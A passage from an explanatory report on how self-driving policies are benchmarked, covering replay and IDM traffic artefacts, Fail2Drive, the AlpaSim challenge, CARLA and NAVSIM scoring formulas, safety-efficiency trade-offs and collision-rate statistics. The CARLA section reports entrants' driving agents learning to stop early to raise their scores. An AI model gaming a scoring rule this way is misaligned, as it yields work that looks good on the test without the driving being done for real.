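2. At 1 second, the car behind starts to accelerate at 2 m/s², as it did in the recording, when the road ahead of it was clearing.
3. At 3 seconds, the ego vehicle pulls away with the same acceleration. The car behind has already covered 4 metres and is moving at 4 m/s.
4. At 3.5 seconds, the car behind has covered 6.25 metres and the ego vehicle 0.25 metres, so the two touch.

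*Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure in AlpaSim in which the ego vehicle stops on time but starts late, and a replayed vehicle hits it from behind. Any attentive driver would have stayed behind the waiting vehicle. Making the policy stop exactly where the human driver stopped, and for exactly as long, did not measurably improve the score. A fault rule can excuse the ego vehicle for such a crash, but if the drive ends there, the test does not show what the policy would have done next.

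False crashes can also occur when the ego vehicle changes lane while the car beside it continues along its recorded path, an example given by NVIDIA, which develops AlpaSim. If the ego vehicle has left the human driver's recorded path, cars that enter the recording late can appear too close to it or on top of it. *DriveZero* (2026), a report by the carmaker Xiaomi on a driving system trained without human demonstrations, describes a safeguard against this. During training, the simulator adds a late car only if the ego vehicle is within 5 metres and 20 degrees of its recorded position and heading, and if the new car would not overlap with anything.

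These errors make replay especially unfair to cautious agents. An agent that slows down whenever it is uncertain will fall behind the recording more often than one that copies human timing, and the replayed vehicles behind it will not slow down in response. A comparison in replayed traffic can therefore count the agent's caution as a driving error.

Replay can also hide danger. If a recorded driver braked to let the original driver merge, the replayed car brakes at the same moment for the policy, even if the policy does not account for the gap.

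### How polite traffic hides a real crash

The usual alternative in nuPlan is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a car-following formula that Dauner and colleagues also tested as a planner. It updates a car's acceleration several times a second, based on the gap to the vehicle ahead and the difference between their speeds.

Suppose the policy pulls out of a side road and is almost stationary in the lane when another car, travelling at 15 m/s, is 25 metres away. A simulated driver that reacts immediately can stop in time by braking at 15² / (2 × 25) = 4.5 m/s². A human who needs one second to react travels 15 metres before braking. Stopping in the remaining 10 metres would take more than 11 m/s², which is more than ordinary tyres can usually provide. The simulator therefore records at worst a near miss for a manoeuvre that would probably cause a crash on a real road.

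The formula also controls only speed along a fixed path. Cars that follow it never cut in or accelerate out of impatience to close a gap. *DriveZero* reports that training the learned policy against copies of itself, which interact more naturally, brought little benefit on nuPlan. It attributes this to nuPlan's IDM traffic, which does not reward better interaction.

*nuPlan-R* (2025) tested how much the choice of traffic matters by replacing nuPlan's IDM drivers with learned ones. The scores of learned planners clearly improved, while those of rule-based planners followed a different trend, so the ranking on nuPlan depended partly on the simulated drivers. The standard traffic may have suited PDM-Closed, the best-known rule-based planner, because it also incorporates IDM.

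Neither kind of traffic gives the true collision rate, but running the same policy in both is still useful. A crash that occurs in both is much less likely to be an artefact of the recording than one that occurs only in replay. Detecting the hidden crash in the example above would require a third test, in which the other drivers react with a human delay.

### Fail2Drive: the same road with a different hazard

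Many teams train their policies on the same kinds of scenario that the benchmark tests. In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) argue that policies may succeed in such tests through memory rather than sound driving. Their benchmark has 100 pairs of routes, with an average route length of about 220 metres. The routes in each pair share a stretch of road, starting points and traffic settings, but one contains a standard CARLA situation and the other an altered version that teams are not allowed to use in training.

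There are 17 types of alteration, in four groups:

- In the robustness group, the correct response is to drive on normally. For example, roadworks occupy a different lane, or a picture of a child appears on a bus stop.
- In the group for steering around obstacles, a parked car stands at an odd angle, the roadworks lack their usual cones or an unfamiliar object blocks the lane.
- In the group for braking, an animal crosses instead of a pedestrian, or the car ahead brakes without brake lights.
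- In the behaviour group, the policy needs a manoeuvre that it has rarely or never practised, such as waiting 60 seconds at a completely blocked road.

The study evaluated each of seven learned models with three random seeds. The table gives their success rates and the falls in percentage points calculated from those rates.

| Model | Main input | Familiar routes | Altered routes | Fall in percentage points | Relative fall |
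|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | Front camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | 7.7 | 19.7% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | 8.7 | 24.0% |
| Orion | Six cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% | 6.0 | 11.5% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | 14.0 | 19.8% |
| SimLingo | Front camera | 79.3% | 55.0% | 24.3 | 30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% | 17.4 | 22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | Exact object positions | 85.0% | 58.0% | 27.0 | 31.8% |
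| Mean | | 63.0% | 48.0% | 15.0 | 22.8% |

The paper's main result, an average fall of 22.8% in success rate, is therefore a relative change. In absolute terms, the models completed about 15 fewer routes per hundred. *BLUE* (2026), a later paper that also uses the benchmark, gives the formula as the altered score minus the familiar score, divided by the familiar score.

The driving score, which gives partial credit for a flawed drive, fell less, by an average of 8.6% on the same routes. A route can also fail without a crash. When textures covered part of the stop signs, SimLingo's stop-sign violations rose from 6% to 33% of drives. SimLingo still recognised the signs, but CARLA penalised it for stopping too far from the line.

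#### Does the fall show memorisation?

In a post quoted by Futurism, Geiger wrote, "What looks like strong benchmark performance may just be strong memorization." The results support this claim much more strongly for some skills than for others.

The largest falls came in the behaviour group, where the paper's combined score, the harmonic mean of driving score and success rate, fell by an average of 53.6% for the four strongest models. But in all four types of scenario in this group, the altered route contains a hazard that the matching familiar route lacks. In one type, the familiar route is an empty road, while a wall blocks the altered route, usually with a photograph of a road printed on it. The four models' scores fell from around 100 to 0. Their failure to handle the wall matters for safety, but it doesn't show that they had memorised how to drive on an empty road, because the altered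 route is also far harder.

The roadworks scenarios are better evidence. PlanT 2.0 receives the exact position of every object, so missed detections cannot explain its failures. Its score fell from 100 to 0 when the benchmark removed the traffic cones but left the large warning sign. TransFuser++ relied on the sign instead, and its score fell from 33 to 0 without it. In both cases something still blocked the lane and the required manoeuvre was no harder, so the models had apparently learned to change lanes in response to a particular cue. These figures come from very few routes, because the 100 pairs are divided among 17 types, with about six pairs per type.

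The results on the braking group are evidence against a broad claim of memorisation. In these scenarios, the hazard remains and mainly its appearance changes, and the four strongest models lost only 7.2% on average. They often stopped for animals that were absent from their training data, although less reliably for low ones such as pigs and crocodiles than for upright ones such as deer. A model that had only memorised whole scenarios would have done much worse.

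On the familiar Fail2Drive routes, which put familiar hazards on new roads, SimLingo's driving score was 82.6, close to its published 85.1 on Bench2Drive, so it had not simply memorised particular streets. Orion scored 53.0, down from 77.8, and TCP scored 24.7, down from 59.9. For these two models, changing the routes lowered driving scores far more than changing the hazards, which lowered them by less than 2 points. The models may have been fitted too closely to Bench2Drive's roads, but the new routes may also be harder.

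A rule-based driver that receives exact information from the simulator succeeded on 97.0% of the familiar routes and 95.3% of the altered ones, so nearly all the routes are solvable. These results don't measure how well rules generalise, because the researchers extended the driver to handle the new scenarios. Human drivers with only the camera view would provide a better comparison, as would a model trained on a wider range of hazards. If such a model did well on a new set of alterations, the failures would seem to come from gaps in the training data that ordinary means can fix.

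Some models avoid obstacles by reacting to cues from training, and a conventional benchmark can fail to detect this. The 22.8% combines the effects of lost cues, harder tasks and traffic violations, so it is not the share of the models' success that comes from memory.

### The AlpaSim challenge

The 2026 AlpaSim challenge addresses memorisation by keeping its test scenes private. KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026), written by one of the organisers, describes thousands of reconstructed scenes from ten countries. Teams submit a complete program, which the organisers run. It must fit within 16 GiB of graphics memory and should produce a new plan every 0.1 seconds. KE:SAI introduced these limits because policies could score well on NAVSIM while being too slow or too large for a real vehicle.

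NVIDIA's *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026) has two tracks, one using NVIDIA's own international recordings and the other using recordings in nuPlan's format. The competition opened in June and reopened in September with a revised evaluation. Each team may make three official submissions a month.

On the international track, a drive scores zero if the ego vehicle causes a collision, leaves the road or strays 4 metres or more from its route. Otherwise, the score depends on how far the vehicle gets compared with the human driver, with full marks for at least 80% of the human's distance. The leaderboard then estimates each policy's ability from its results across the scenes, using a statistical model from educational testing.

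The organisers corrected the scoring several times. In an early version, the scoring produced violations in some scenes even when the vehicle followed the human driver's path exactly, and the check for leaving the road was off for the nuPlan track. On 22 October they fixed another error that had wrongly failed vehicles for straying from the route, and recalculated the existing results. Running the recorded human drive through the scorer is a simple way to find such errors before a competition starts.

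Submissions for the international track closed on 31 October. The nuPlan deadline moved to 16 November after complaints about when the organisers released a strong new baseline. The organisers planned to do extra runs for at least the top three teams in each track, then choose the international winners by 15 November and the nuPlan winners by 23 November.

*Lao Siji* reports third place on the international track's private leaderboard before those extra runs. Its team started with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that can keep a car in its lane but can't turn at junctions, and retrained 5% of the parameters inside AlpaSim. The average score on 433 practice scenes rose from 0.377 to 0.907. The team also used these scenes to choose between versions of its policy, so 0.907 is probably somewhat too high.

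The same experiments show that the test can expose at-fault collisions with a vehicle ahead. The final policy caused such a collision in about 15 of the 433 scenes (3.5%), and in 76 without a hand-written rule that limits speed behind another vehicle. Retraining in the simulator had greatly improved the steering but hardly changed the number of front collisions, so most of the policy's protection against hitting other vehicles came from the original system and the rule.

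The scoring can also fail to penalize dangerous haste. In 31 of the 35 front collisions for which Gao and colleagues knew the human's timing, the policy was ahead of the human, by a median of 2 seconds. The scorer also ignores traffic lights, so a policy that runs a red light can still receive full marks if no replayed car is crossing. Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026), who entered the same track, warn in *AXE* that their planner can drive through a red light because its training labels contain no information about the lights.

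### Leading scores and how far they transfer

In the first nuPlan challenge, in 2023, the entry with the best closed-loop score was mostly rule-based, according to *Towards learning-based planning* (2024). Learned policies have since outscored PDM-Closed, the rule-based standard. The main version in *CaRL* (2025) scored 91.3 out of 100 with replayed traffic and 90.6 with reactive traffic. Another version scored 93.87 and 93.12, which the paper describes as the first time a purely learned policy beat PDM-Closed in both traffic settings.

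In September 2026, *DriveZero* reported that DriveRL, the part of its system that receives exact object positions, averaged 93.57 across three nuPlan test sets with both kinds of traffic and beat the replayed human drive on all three. The camera-based policy that learns from DriveRL, also called DriveZero, was tested on other benchmarks. It scored 95.3 on NAVSIM's first version, where the human driver scores 94.8, but only 57.1 on the harder test set of the second version.

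*TerraZero* (July 2026) claims the top result among reinforcement-learning planners on one of these nuPlan sets with reactive traffic, ahead of Gigaflow at 93.8. Because this result covers a single setting, it cannot be ranked against DriveRL's average over six. *TerraZero* lists CaRL at 90.60, which is the score of the main version rather than the stronger variant.

*TerraTransfer++* (October 2026) reports the best HUGSIM result found, scoring 0.548 across 436 scenarios based on the path the vehicle drove and 0.528 based on the planned paths, which HUGSIM normally uses. DriveZero had reported 0.466 a month earlier. HUGSIM leaves more room for improvement than NAVSIM or nuPlan.

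Results on one benchmark often don't carry over to another. *LaWanle* compared five models on three benchmarks. The models completed an average of 64% of the turns on the benchmark their developers had trained them on or reported results for, and 36% on the other two. In *Lao Siji*'s comparison, the four planners that had never trained in AlpaSim each failed at least half of its scenes. One of them, DrivoR, had the highest score on NAVSIM's first version. Unfamiliar images, rather than poor driving decisions, may explain some of these failures.

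Testing a policy on several benchmarks without tuning it for each one is more demanding than testing it on a single benchmark. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2 November 2026) did this for a camera-based policy on six benchmarks. The policy performed about as well as the best published policies that learned only by imitating humans. Its developers had trained it in stages to discourage two shortcuts. One is steering towards route markers without checking the road. The other is keeping the current speed because human drivers usually do, which makes a policy brake too late when the car ahead slows down.

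### Do any of them score uncertainty?

The standard scores of all these benchmarks measure only how the agent drives. The policy outputs an action or a path, and the benchmark scores it on collisions, progress and rule violations. Correctly recognising an unfamiliar situation doesn't improve the score unless the agent also drives differently, and there is no penalty for confident mistakes that happen not to cause a crash.

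The scoring rules affect how cautiously an agent can drive without losing points. If the human driver covered 200 metres in an AlpaSim scene, the ego vehicle can cover 160 metres and still receive full marks, so it can slow down somewhat when uncertain. On Fail2Drive's blocked roads, the correct response is to stop and wait. The models in that study mostly continued as if the road were clear, and a working uncertainty estimate with a backup policy could have helped them.

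A tester cannot tell from driving behaviour alone whether an agent was uncertain. PlanT 2.0 and SimLingo drove about 10% slower when Fail2Drive added irrelevant objects, which Gerstenecker and colleagues interpret as a sign of uncertainty. But the models may equally have been confident that they needed to slow down for the roadworks in the next lane. To distinguish these explanations, the tester would have to record an uncertainty estimate on both routes of a pair, which none of the standard scores requires.

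## Measuring safety and efficiency together

A driving agent can avoid causing collisions by never moving, or avoid waiting by ignoring other traffic, so testers have to measure both crashes and delay. To compare agents, somebody also has to decide how much delay a prevented crash is worth. Some benchmarks decide this in advance by combining the two measures into a single score, while others report them separately and leave the decision to the reader.

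### Crashes and near misses

The collision rate is the share of episodes that end in a crash, so it depends on episode length. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues, 2024) reports that Bench2Drive's routes are about 150 metres long, while the validation routes for CARLA's own leaderboard average 12.4 kilometres. A policy that crashed on one route in a hundred would crash about once every 15 kilometres on the short routes and once every 1,240 kilometres on the long ones.

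Counting collisions per kilometre corrects for route length, and CARLA's leaderboard reports infractions this way. But adding kilometres without hazards lowers the rate even if the policy handles junctions no better. For a test with one danger per drive, such as the truck's junction, collisions per episode are easier to interpret.

Both rates count a scrape and a high-speed crash equally. Impact speed, the vehicle's speed when it hits something, distinguishes the two kinds of collision. A vehicle's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed, so hitting a wall at 12 m/s involves 16 times the energy of hitting it at 3 m/s.

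The average impact speed can rise even when a policy becomes safer. Suppose a policy has ten crashes, eight at 2 m/s and two at 12 m/s, for an average of 4 m/s. If an improved version prevents the eight slow crashes, the average rises to 12 m/s. Counting the crashes above a chosen speed avoids this problem.

Near misses happen more often than crashes, so testers have more events to compare. The usual measure is time to collision, which is the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which it is closing. If a car travels at 14 m/s and is 20 metres behind another travelling at 9 m/s, the gap closes at 5 m/s and the time to collision is 4 seconds. Testers set a threshold and count how often the time to collision falls below it. *MORE* (2026) describes NAVSIM's version, which assumes constant speeds and headings and checks whether the time to collision stays above a safety threshold.

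Time to collision assumes that both cars keep their current speeds, so it can miss some dangers. If two cars both travel at 15 m/s with 5 metres between them, the gap is not closing and the time to collision is infinite, yet the follower could not react in time if the leader braked hard. Yan and colleagues instead use a safe distance, the smallest gap at which the follower can still avoid a collision if the leader brakes as hard as possible. If both cars can brake equally hard and the follower takes one second to react, it needs a gap of 15 metres, so it is 10 metres too close.

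### Finishing the drive

The truck's test counts each run as a success, a collision or a timeout, so a low collision rate may simply mean that the truck often ran out of time.

Bench2Drive uses a stricter definition of success, which requires the vehicle to complete the route without any infraction. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) points out that this success rate does not reflect how serious a failure is, so running a stop sign counts the same as hitting a pedestrian.

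Progress metrics give partial credit for unfinished drives. CARLA measures the percentage of the route completed, and NAVSIM compares the distance covered with an estimate of how far the vehicle could safely have gone. A vehicle can crash and still score well on progress alone. Zimmerlin and colleagues describe a model that turned left across oncoming traffic, hit a car, returned to its lane and completed the route.

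*ReBound* (Honda, Kada and Hosogaya, 2026), which compared methods for driving a tenth-scale racing car, reports the opposite failure, a low collision rate without useful driving. On the smallest simulated track, a planner that samples thousands of possible manoeuvres had no collisions because it stopped in front of walls, while the paper's own learned policy crashed in 3% of drives.

The reward in that study shows the difference because it sums the car's speed over all steps and subtracts a collision penalty that grows with impact speed. The planner scored 7.6 and the learned policy 139.7. Over 500 steps, the planner's score corresponds to an average speed of about 0.15 m/s, on a track with a limit of 3 m/s. On the two larger tracks, the planner crashed in 100% and 83% of its drives, compared with 30% and 33% for the learned policy.

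Crossing time measures delay directly, but its meaning depends on which episodes the tester includes. Hoel and colleagues define it as the mean duration of all episodes, including those that end in a crash. The truck reaches the junction after about 13 seconds at top speed, so an agent that drove straight into another car in every episode would have a shorter crossing time than any agent in the study. Timeouts also distort the average, because each counts as 100 seconds however much longer the truck would have waited.

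Averaging crossing times over only the successful drives removes the early crashes but introduces another bias. If one agent crosses in every episode and another crosses only when the road is nearly empty, the second may have the lower average because its difficult episodes are excluded. A fairer comparison would use only the episodes in which both agents crossed, and include collisions and timeouts alongside the average times.

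### CARLA's driving score

CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* combines progress and infractions into a driving score for each route:

driving score = R × P, where P = 1 / (1 + Σ cⱼnⱼ)

R is the percentage of the route completed, nⱼ is the number of infractions of type j, and cⱼ is the weight of that type. The overall score is the average over all routes. An earlier version, which CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* describes, instead multiplied the score by a factor pⱼ for every infraction:

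P = Π pⱼ^nⱼ

A higher weight means a larger penalty in version 2.1, while a lower factor means a larger penalty in version 2.0.

| Infraction | Weight c in version 2.1 | Factor p in version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Hitting another vehicle | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Hitting a fixed object | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Running a red light | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Failing to yield to an emergency vehicle | 0.40 | 0.70 |
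| Staying blocked in a scenario for 4 minutes | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Driving much slower than nearby traffic | Up to 0.40 | As low as 0.70 |

The leaderboard applies the penalty for slow driving each time the vehicle completes a quarter of the route. Distance driven off the road earns no credit. The penalty for a collision depends on what the vehicle hits, not on the vehicle's speed.

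For one collision with a vehicle, the two formulas give almost the same result, 0.59 in version 2.1 and 0.60 in version 2.0. After five such collisions, P is 0.22 in the new version and 0.08 in the old one. The old formula could therefore make it profitable to stop early. If a policy collects infractions at a steady rate, its expected score after completing a fraction x of a route of L kilometres is

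100 × x × I^(Lx)

where I is the average factor by which infractions reduce the score per kilometre. The score is highest at x = −1 / (L ln I), or at the end of the route if that value exceeds 1. Zimmerlin and colleagues estimated I at 0.43 for their model and L at 10.3 kilometres, which puts the best stopping point after only 11.5% of the route.

They then made the car stop after about 1.5 kilometres. Its score rose from 0.96 to 5.10, although it completed 11% of the average route instead of 69%. They proposed the score 100 × x × I, where x is progress and I is the infraction factor per kilometre, so that the expected score rises steadily with distance.

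CARLA took a different approach, replacing its scoring formula in March 2025. It reported that entrants had learned to stop early, and advised against comparing scores from the two versions. If infractions occur at a steady rate, the new score is 100x / (1 + kx), where x is the fraction of the route completed and k is the weighted number of infractions expected on a full route. This score increases with x for every value of k, so driving further always raises the expected score.

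Stopping can still earn a higher score if the danger lies near the end of the route. Suppose an agent has completed 90% of a route without an infraction, and finishing would carry a 50% chance of hitting a pedestrian. Stopping gives 90 points, while driving on gives an expected 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 50 = 75. Stopping scores higher whenever the chance of a collision is above 20%. It is reasonable that an agent scores higher here for recognising the danger and refusing to continue.

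*PlanT 2.0* reported the normalised score of Zimmerlin and colleagues on long routes but still used the older, official multiplied score on Bench2Drive. Bench2Drive's short routes each have one scripted hazard, so repeated infractions should be uncommon and the choice of formula matters less.

#### How the penalty can reverse a ranking

Consider two invented agents. Hasty completes every route but hits two vehicles on each, while Careful hits nothing but completes only 40% of each route. Leaving out penalties for slow driving, they score as follows:

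| Formula | Hasty | Careful | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 2.0 | 36.0 | 40.0 | Careful |
| Version 2.1, weight 0.70 per vehicle hit | 41.7 | 40.0 | Hasty |
| Version 2.1, weight raised to 0.80 | 38.5 | 40.0 | Careful |

The driving is identical in all three rows, but the ranking changes when the weight passes 0.75. The test data do not show whether 0.70 or 0.80 is the right weight.

### NAVSIM's score

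NAVSIM scores a four-second plan. *SafeDrive* (2026) gives the structure of the first version's formula, the Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS), which with the standard weights is

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

NC (no at-fault collision) is 1 if the plan causes no collision, ½ if it causes one with a fixed object and 0 if it causes one with a road user. DAC is 1 if the vehicle stays on the drivable area and 0 otherwise. EP is progress, from 0 to 1, relative to the safe maximum estimated by the rule-based planner PDM-Closed. TTC is 1 if the time to collision stays above the threshold, and C is 1 if the ride is comfortable. Benchmarks usually multiply the result by 100.

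The second version, the Extended PDMS (EPDMS), adds rules and replaces the comfort term. With the official weights in *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), the formula is

EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·HC + 2·LK + 2·EC) / 16

DDC checks that the vehicle drives in the correct direction, and TLC checks that it obeys traffic lights. HC and EC both measure smoothness, and EC does so by comparing successive plans. LK checks that the vehicle does not stay too far from the middle of its lane for long. This check does not apply at junctions, where *DriveVLA-M0* (2026) notes that the centre line may be unreliable.

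*Driving on Registers* (2026) explains that a zero in any multiplied term makes the whole score zero, while the added terms can compensate for one another. A scene therefore scores zero if the vehicle collides with another road user. But the benchmark then averages over scenes, so higher scores in other scenes can offset a crash.

Suppose one agent earns full marks in 90% of scenes but causes a collision in the other 10%. Its average PDMS is 90. Another agent never crashes and earns full marks for everything except progress, where it scores 0.76. Its PDMS is also 90, since (5 × 0.76 + 7) / 12 = 0.90. NAVSIM thus gives the same score to an agent that crashes in 10% of scenes and one that never crashes but makes 24% less progress.

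A stationary vehicle also scores surprisingly well. If a plan keeps a waiting car still when it could safely pull away, EP is 0 but every other term can be 1. The plan then scores 7/12 (58 points) in version 1 and 11/16 (69 points) in version 2. CARLA's formula would give zero to a car that never moved.

Moderate caution lowers the score much less than driving off the road does. KE:SAI gives the example of a car that slows from 100 to 70 km/h and scores 0.70 on a simplified version of the NAVSIM score, while a car that swerves off the road scores 0. In the full PDMS formula, losing 30% of the possible progress lowers the score by only 12.5 points out of 100 if all other terms are perfect.

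#### Comparisons with the human driver

*Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026) describes another change in version 2: a term becomes 1 if the recorded human path violates the same rule. This avoids penalising a policy for crossing a line to pass a parked lorry, for instance, if the human had to do the same.

For the two-stage test, the benchmark multiplies the score for the original scene by a weighted average of scores for nearby follow-up scenes, so a policy that scores 75 at both stages receives about 56. This helps explain why two-stage results are much lower than single-stage ones. Scores with the same name may also differ in meaning. *DriveFuture* (2026), for example, reports EPDMS values from before and after a correction to the human comparison as separate measures.

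Comparisons with human driving can also give badly misleading results. *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested NAVSIM 2.2 with a driving policy that received no information about its route or other vehicles and drove straight ahead. In one software set-up, this policy scored 79.6 on 12,146 scenes, while a replay of the human drive scored 74.0.

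The cause was a numerical fault in the step that reconstructs the vehicle's speed. It sent simulated vehicles kilometres away from their planned paths, in the human replay as well as the blind driver's runs. Because the human replay also appeared to leave the road in nearly every scene, the scoring gave the blind driver full marks for staying on the road. The blind driver also had fewer recorded at-fault collisions than the human replay (4.9% against 10.7%), probably because its simulated position was so far from the traffic.

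When Wei and colleagues bypassed the faulty step for both paths, the human replay scored 88.9 and the blind driver 13.3. On a smaller set of 450 scenes, replacing only the faulty calculation put the blind driver last again, even with the human comparison on. The original fault was therefore in the calculation, but the comparison turned the error shared by both paths into high scores.

For one published set of plans, Wei and colleagues reproduced the reported score of 41.7 with working software and obtained 0 with the faulty set-up, so the fault does not mean that published NAVSIM scores are generally wrong. Their audit does support the simple precaution of running a blind driver through the scoring software and checking that it comes last.

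### The safety-efficiency frontier

A tester can plot each agent's collision rate against its crossing time instead of combining the two into a single score with a fixed weight for crashes. One agent dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. The agents that no other agent dominates form the safety-efficiency frontier. Choosing an agent outside the frontier means accepting more crashes, more delay or both, with no gain on either measure.

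Hoel and colleagues tested 22 agent settings in dense traffic at the truck's junction. Six are on the frontier by their average results. IQN is a single network that estimates the range of possible returns, RPF is a group of ten networks whose disagreement indicates epistemic uncertainty, and EQN combines the two. The figures after ± are standard deviations over five training seeds, and the last column compares each row with the one above.

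| Agent | Uncertainty threshold | Collisions | Crossing time | Added delay per collision avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPF, simplest version (β = 0) | None | 3.0 ± 0.2% | 29.4 ± 0.3 s | |
| EQN | None | 0.9 ± 0.1% | 32.0 ± 0.2 s | 124 s |
| EQN | Aleatoric, 3.0 | 0.6 ± 0.2% | 33.8 ± 0.3 s | 600 s |
| IQN | Aleatoric, 3.0 | 0.5 ± 0.2% | 34.7 ± 1.3 s | 900 s |
| IQN | Aleatoric, 2.0 | 0.2 ± 0.1% | 39.2 ± 1.0 s | 1,500 s |
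| EQN | Aleatoric, 1.5, and epistemic, 1.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0% | 48.9 ± 1.6 s | 4,850 s |

The last column is the increase in crossing time divided by the decrease in the collision rate. In 1,000 episodes, replacing the RPF agent with the EQN agent without a threshold would prevent 21 collisions and add 2,600 seconds of crossing time, or 124 seconds per collision prevented. Preventing further collisions adds more time per collision because the truck has to wait in more and more episodes where there would have been no collision anyway.

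The standard DQN agent crashed in 4.0% of episodes and took 31.7 seconds on average. The simplest RPF agent was both safer and faster, so DQN is not on the frontier. Almost any of the other agents would therefore look good on safety if compared with DQN alone.

#### Which differences are reliable

The gap between the first two agents is large compared with the variation between seeds. The two agents with an aleatoric threshold of 3.0 differ by only 0.1 percentage points in collisions and 0.9 seconds in crossing time, while the IQN agent alone varies by 0.2 points and 1.3 seconds between seeds. Their order could easily change with new training runs, so the figure of 900 seconds has little meaning.

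Rounding adds to the uncertainty at the safe end. A reported change from 0.2% to 0.0% could be an actual decrease of 0.10 to 0.25 percentage points. The extra driving time per collision avoided in this final step could therefore be between about 3,900 and 9,700 seconds, even without any variation between seeds. The 0.0% is also consistent with up to two crashes in the five trained agents' 5,000 test drives.

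Early crashes shorten the crossing times in this table, but only slightly. If the RPF agent's crashes all happened at the earliest possible moment, after about 13 seconds, its other episodes would average 29.9 seconds instead of 29.4. The same correction for the EQN agent reduces the first time-per-collision figure from 124 to about 108 seconds. The later figures barely change because those agents rarely crash.

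Timeouts could matter more, but the dense-traffic results list only collisions and crossing times. Arithmetically, the safest agent on the frontier could have averaged 48.9 seconds even if the truck had failed to cross in about 41% of episodes. The actual share is probably much lower, but the collision rate and crossing time cannot show how often this agent completed its task.

#### Choosing a point

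An operator can choose an agent by deciding how many seconds of delay one prevented crash is worth, multiplying that figure by each agent's collision rate, adding the agent's crossing time, and picking the lowest total. At 100 seconds per crash, that is the simplest RPF agent. At 1,000 seconds, the two agents with an aleatoric threshold of 3.0 are nearly tied for the lowest total. At 5,000 seconds, the safest agent has the lowest total by a small margin.

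These figures for delay per avoided collision apply only to traffic that never brakes for the truck. With attentive drivers, the same extra waiting would avoid fewer collisions, so the delay per avoided collision would be greater.

The reward used in training puts a much lower value on avoiding a crash. A collision lowers the agent's return by 20 points compared with a successful crossing, and each second of delay lowers it by about half a point. Ignoring near misses, one crash is worth about 40 seconds of delay, which is less than the delay added per crash avoided at any step along the frontier. Ranking these agents by average return would tend to favour the fastest ones, so a tester who gives safety more weight than the reward does needs to report collisions separately.

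The dominated agents also help compare the thresholds. With an aleatoric threshold of 1.5 and no epistemic threshold, EQN crashed in 0.3% of episodes and took 47.2 seconds. Adding the epistemic threshold removed the remaining recorded collisions and added only 1.7 seconds. Tightening the aleatoric threshold to 1.0 instead also removed them but added 23.9 seconds. In this test, checking for both kinds of uncertainty prevented the last crashes with much less delay than using a stricter threshold for one.

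### Training for the worst half of outcomes

Training can also make an agent more cautious. Hoel and colleagues trained some IQN agents to maximise the average of only the worst outcomes. A parameter α sets the share included, so at α = 0.5 the average covers the worst half.

In sparse traffic, the cautious agent crashed in 0.1% of episodes, compared with 10.8% for the ordinary agent, but crossing time rose from 15.8 to 24.0 seconds. The cautious agent slowed down near the blind corner so that it could still stop, instead of driving through at full speed. Crashes ended some of the ordinary agent's episodes early, but if they all happened 13 seconds in, its remaining episodes would average only about 16.1 seconds. Most of the extra delay therefore comes from the change in driving.

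The delay per collision avoided was about 77 seconds in sparse traffic. In dense traffic, the same change in training reduced the collision rate from 1.7% to 0.6% and added 4 seconds of delay, or about 360 seconds per collision avoided. The ordinary agent already waited for gaps there and had a better view, so slowing down probably prevented fewer crashes.

Thresholds did somewhat better than cautious training in dense traffic. With α = 0.1, the IQN agent crashed in 0.2% of episodes and took 45.0 seconds. The ordinary IQN agent with an aleatoric threshold of 2.0 had the same collision rate but took 39.2 seconds. Hoel and colleagues call the two approaches' results similar, but emphasise that an operator can adjust the threshold after training, whereas each new value of α requires training another agent. However, the threshold works only where a safe backup policy exists.

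## How many test drives a collision rate needs

In dense traffic, the IQN agents that Hoel and colleagues trained on the worst quarter of outcomes crashed in 0.4% of episodes, and those trained on the worst tenth crashed in 0.2%. In 1,000 test drives, these rates amount to four and two crashes respectively. A difference of two crashes could easily be due to chance, so a tester has to estimate how far the observed rate may be from the true rate, which is the rate an unlimited number of drives would give.

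### The range around an observed rate

Each drive either ends in a crash or does not. If n drives are independent and each has the same chance p of a crash, the number of crashes x follows the binomial distribution:

P(x) = n! / (x!(n − x)!) × pˣ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ

A 95% confidence interval works backwards from the observed count to a range of true rates. The method behind it captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests. When crashes are fairly common, a simple formula is accurate enough:

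p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂) / n), where p̂ = x / n

For 40 crashes in 1,000 drives, the normal approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of 2.8% to 5.2% for the collision rate. For two crashes, it gives −0.08% to 0.48%, which includes impossible negative rates. The exact method avoids this. For two crashes, its upper limit is the true rate at which two or fewer crashes would occur only 2.5% of the time, and its lower limit is the rate at which two or more would occur only 2.5% of the time. The resulting interval is 0.02% to 0.72%. For four crashes, the interval is 0.11% to 1.02%, and the two intervals overlap over most of their length.

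A test without any crash also leaves a range. The chance of no crash in n independent drives is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest true rate that would still produce such a clean result 5% of the time is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. A policy with no crashes in 1,000 drives could still have a true crash rate of 0.3%, or about one crash in 330 drives.

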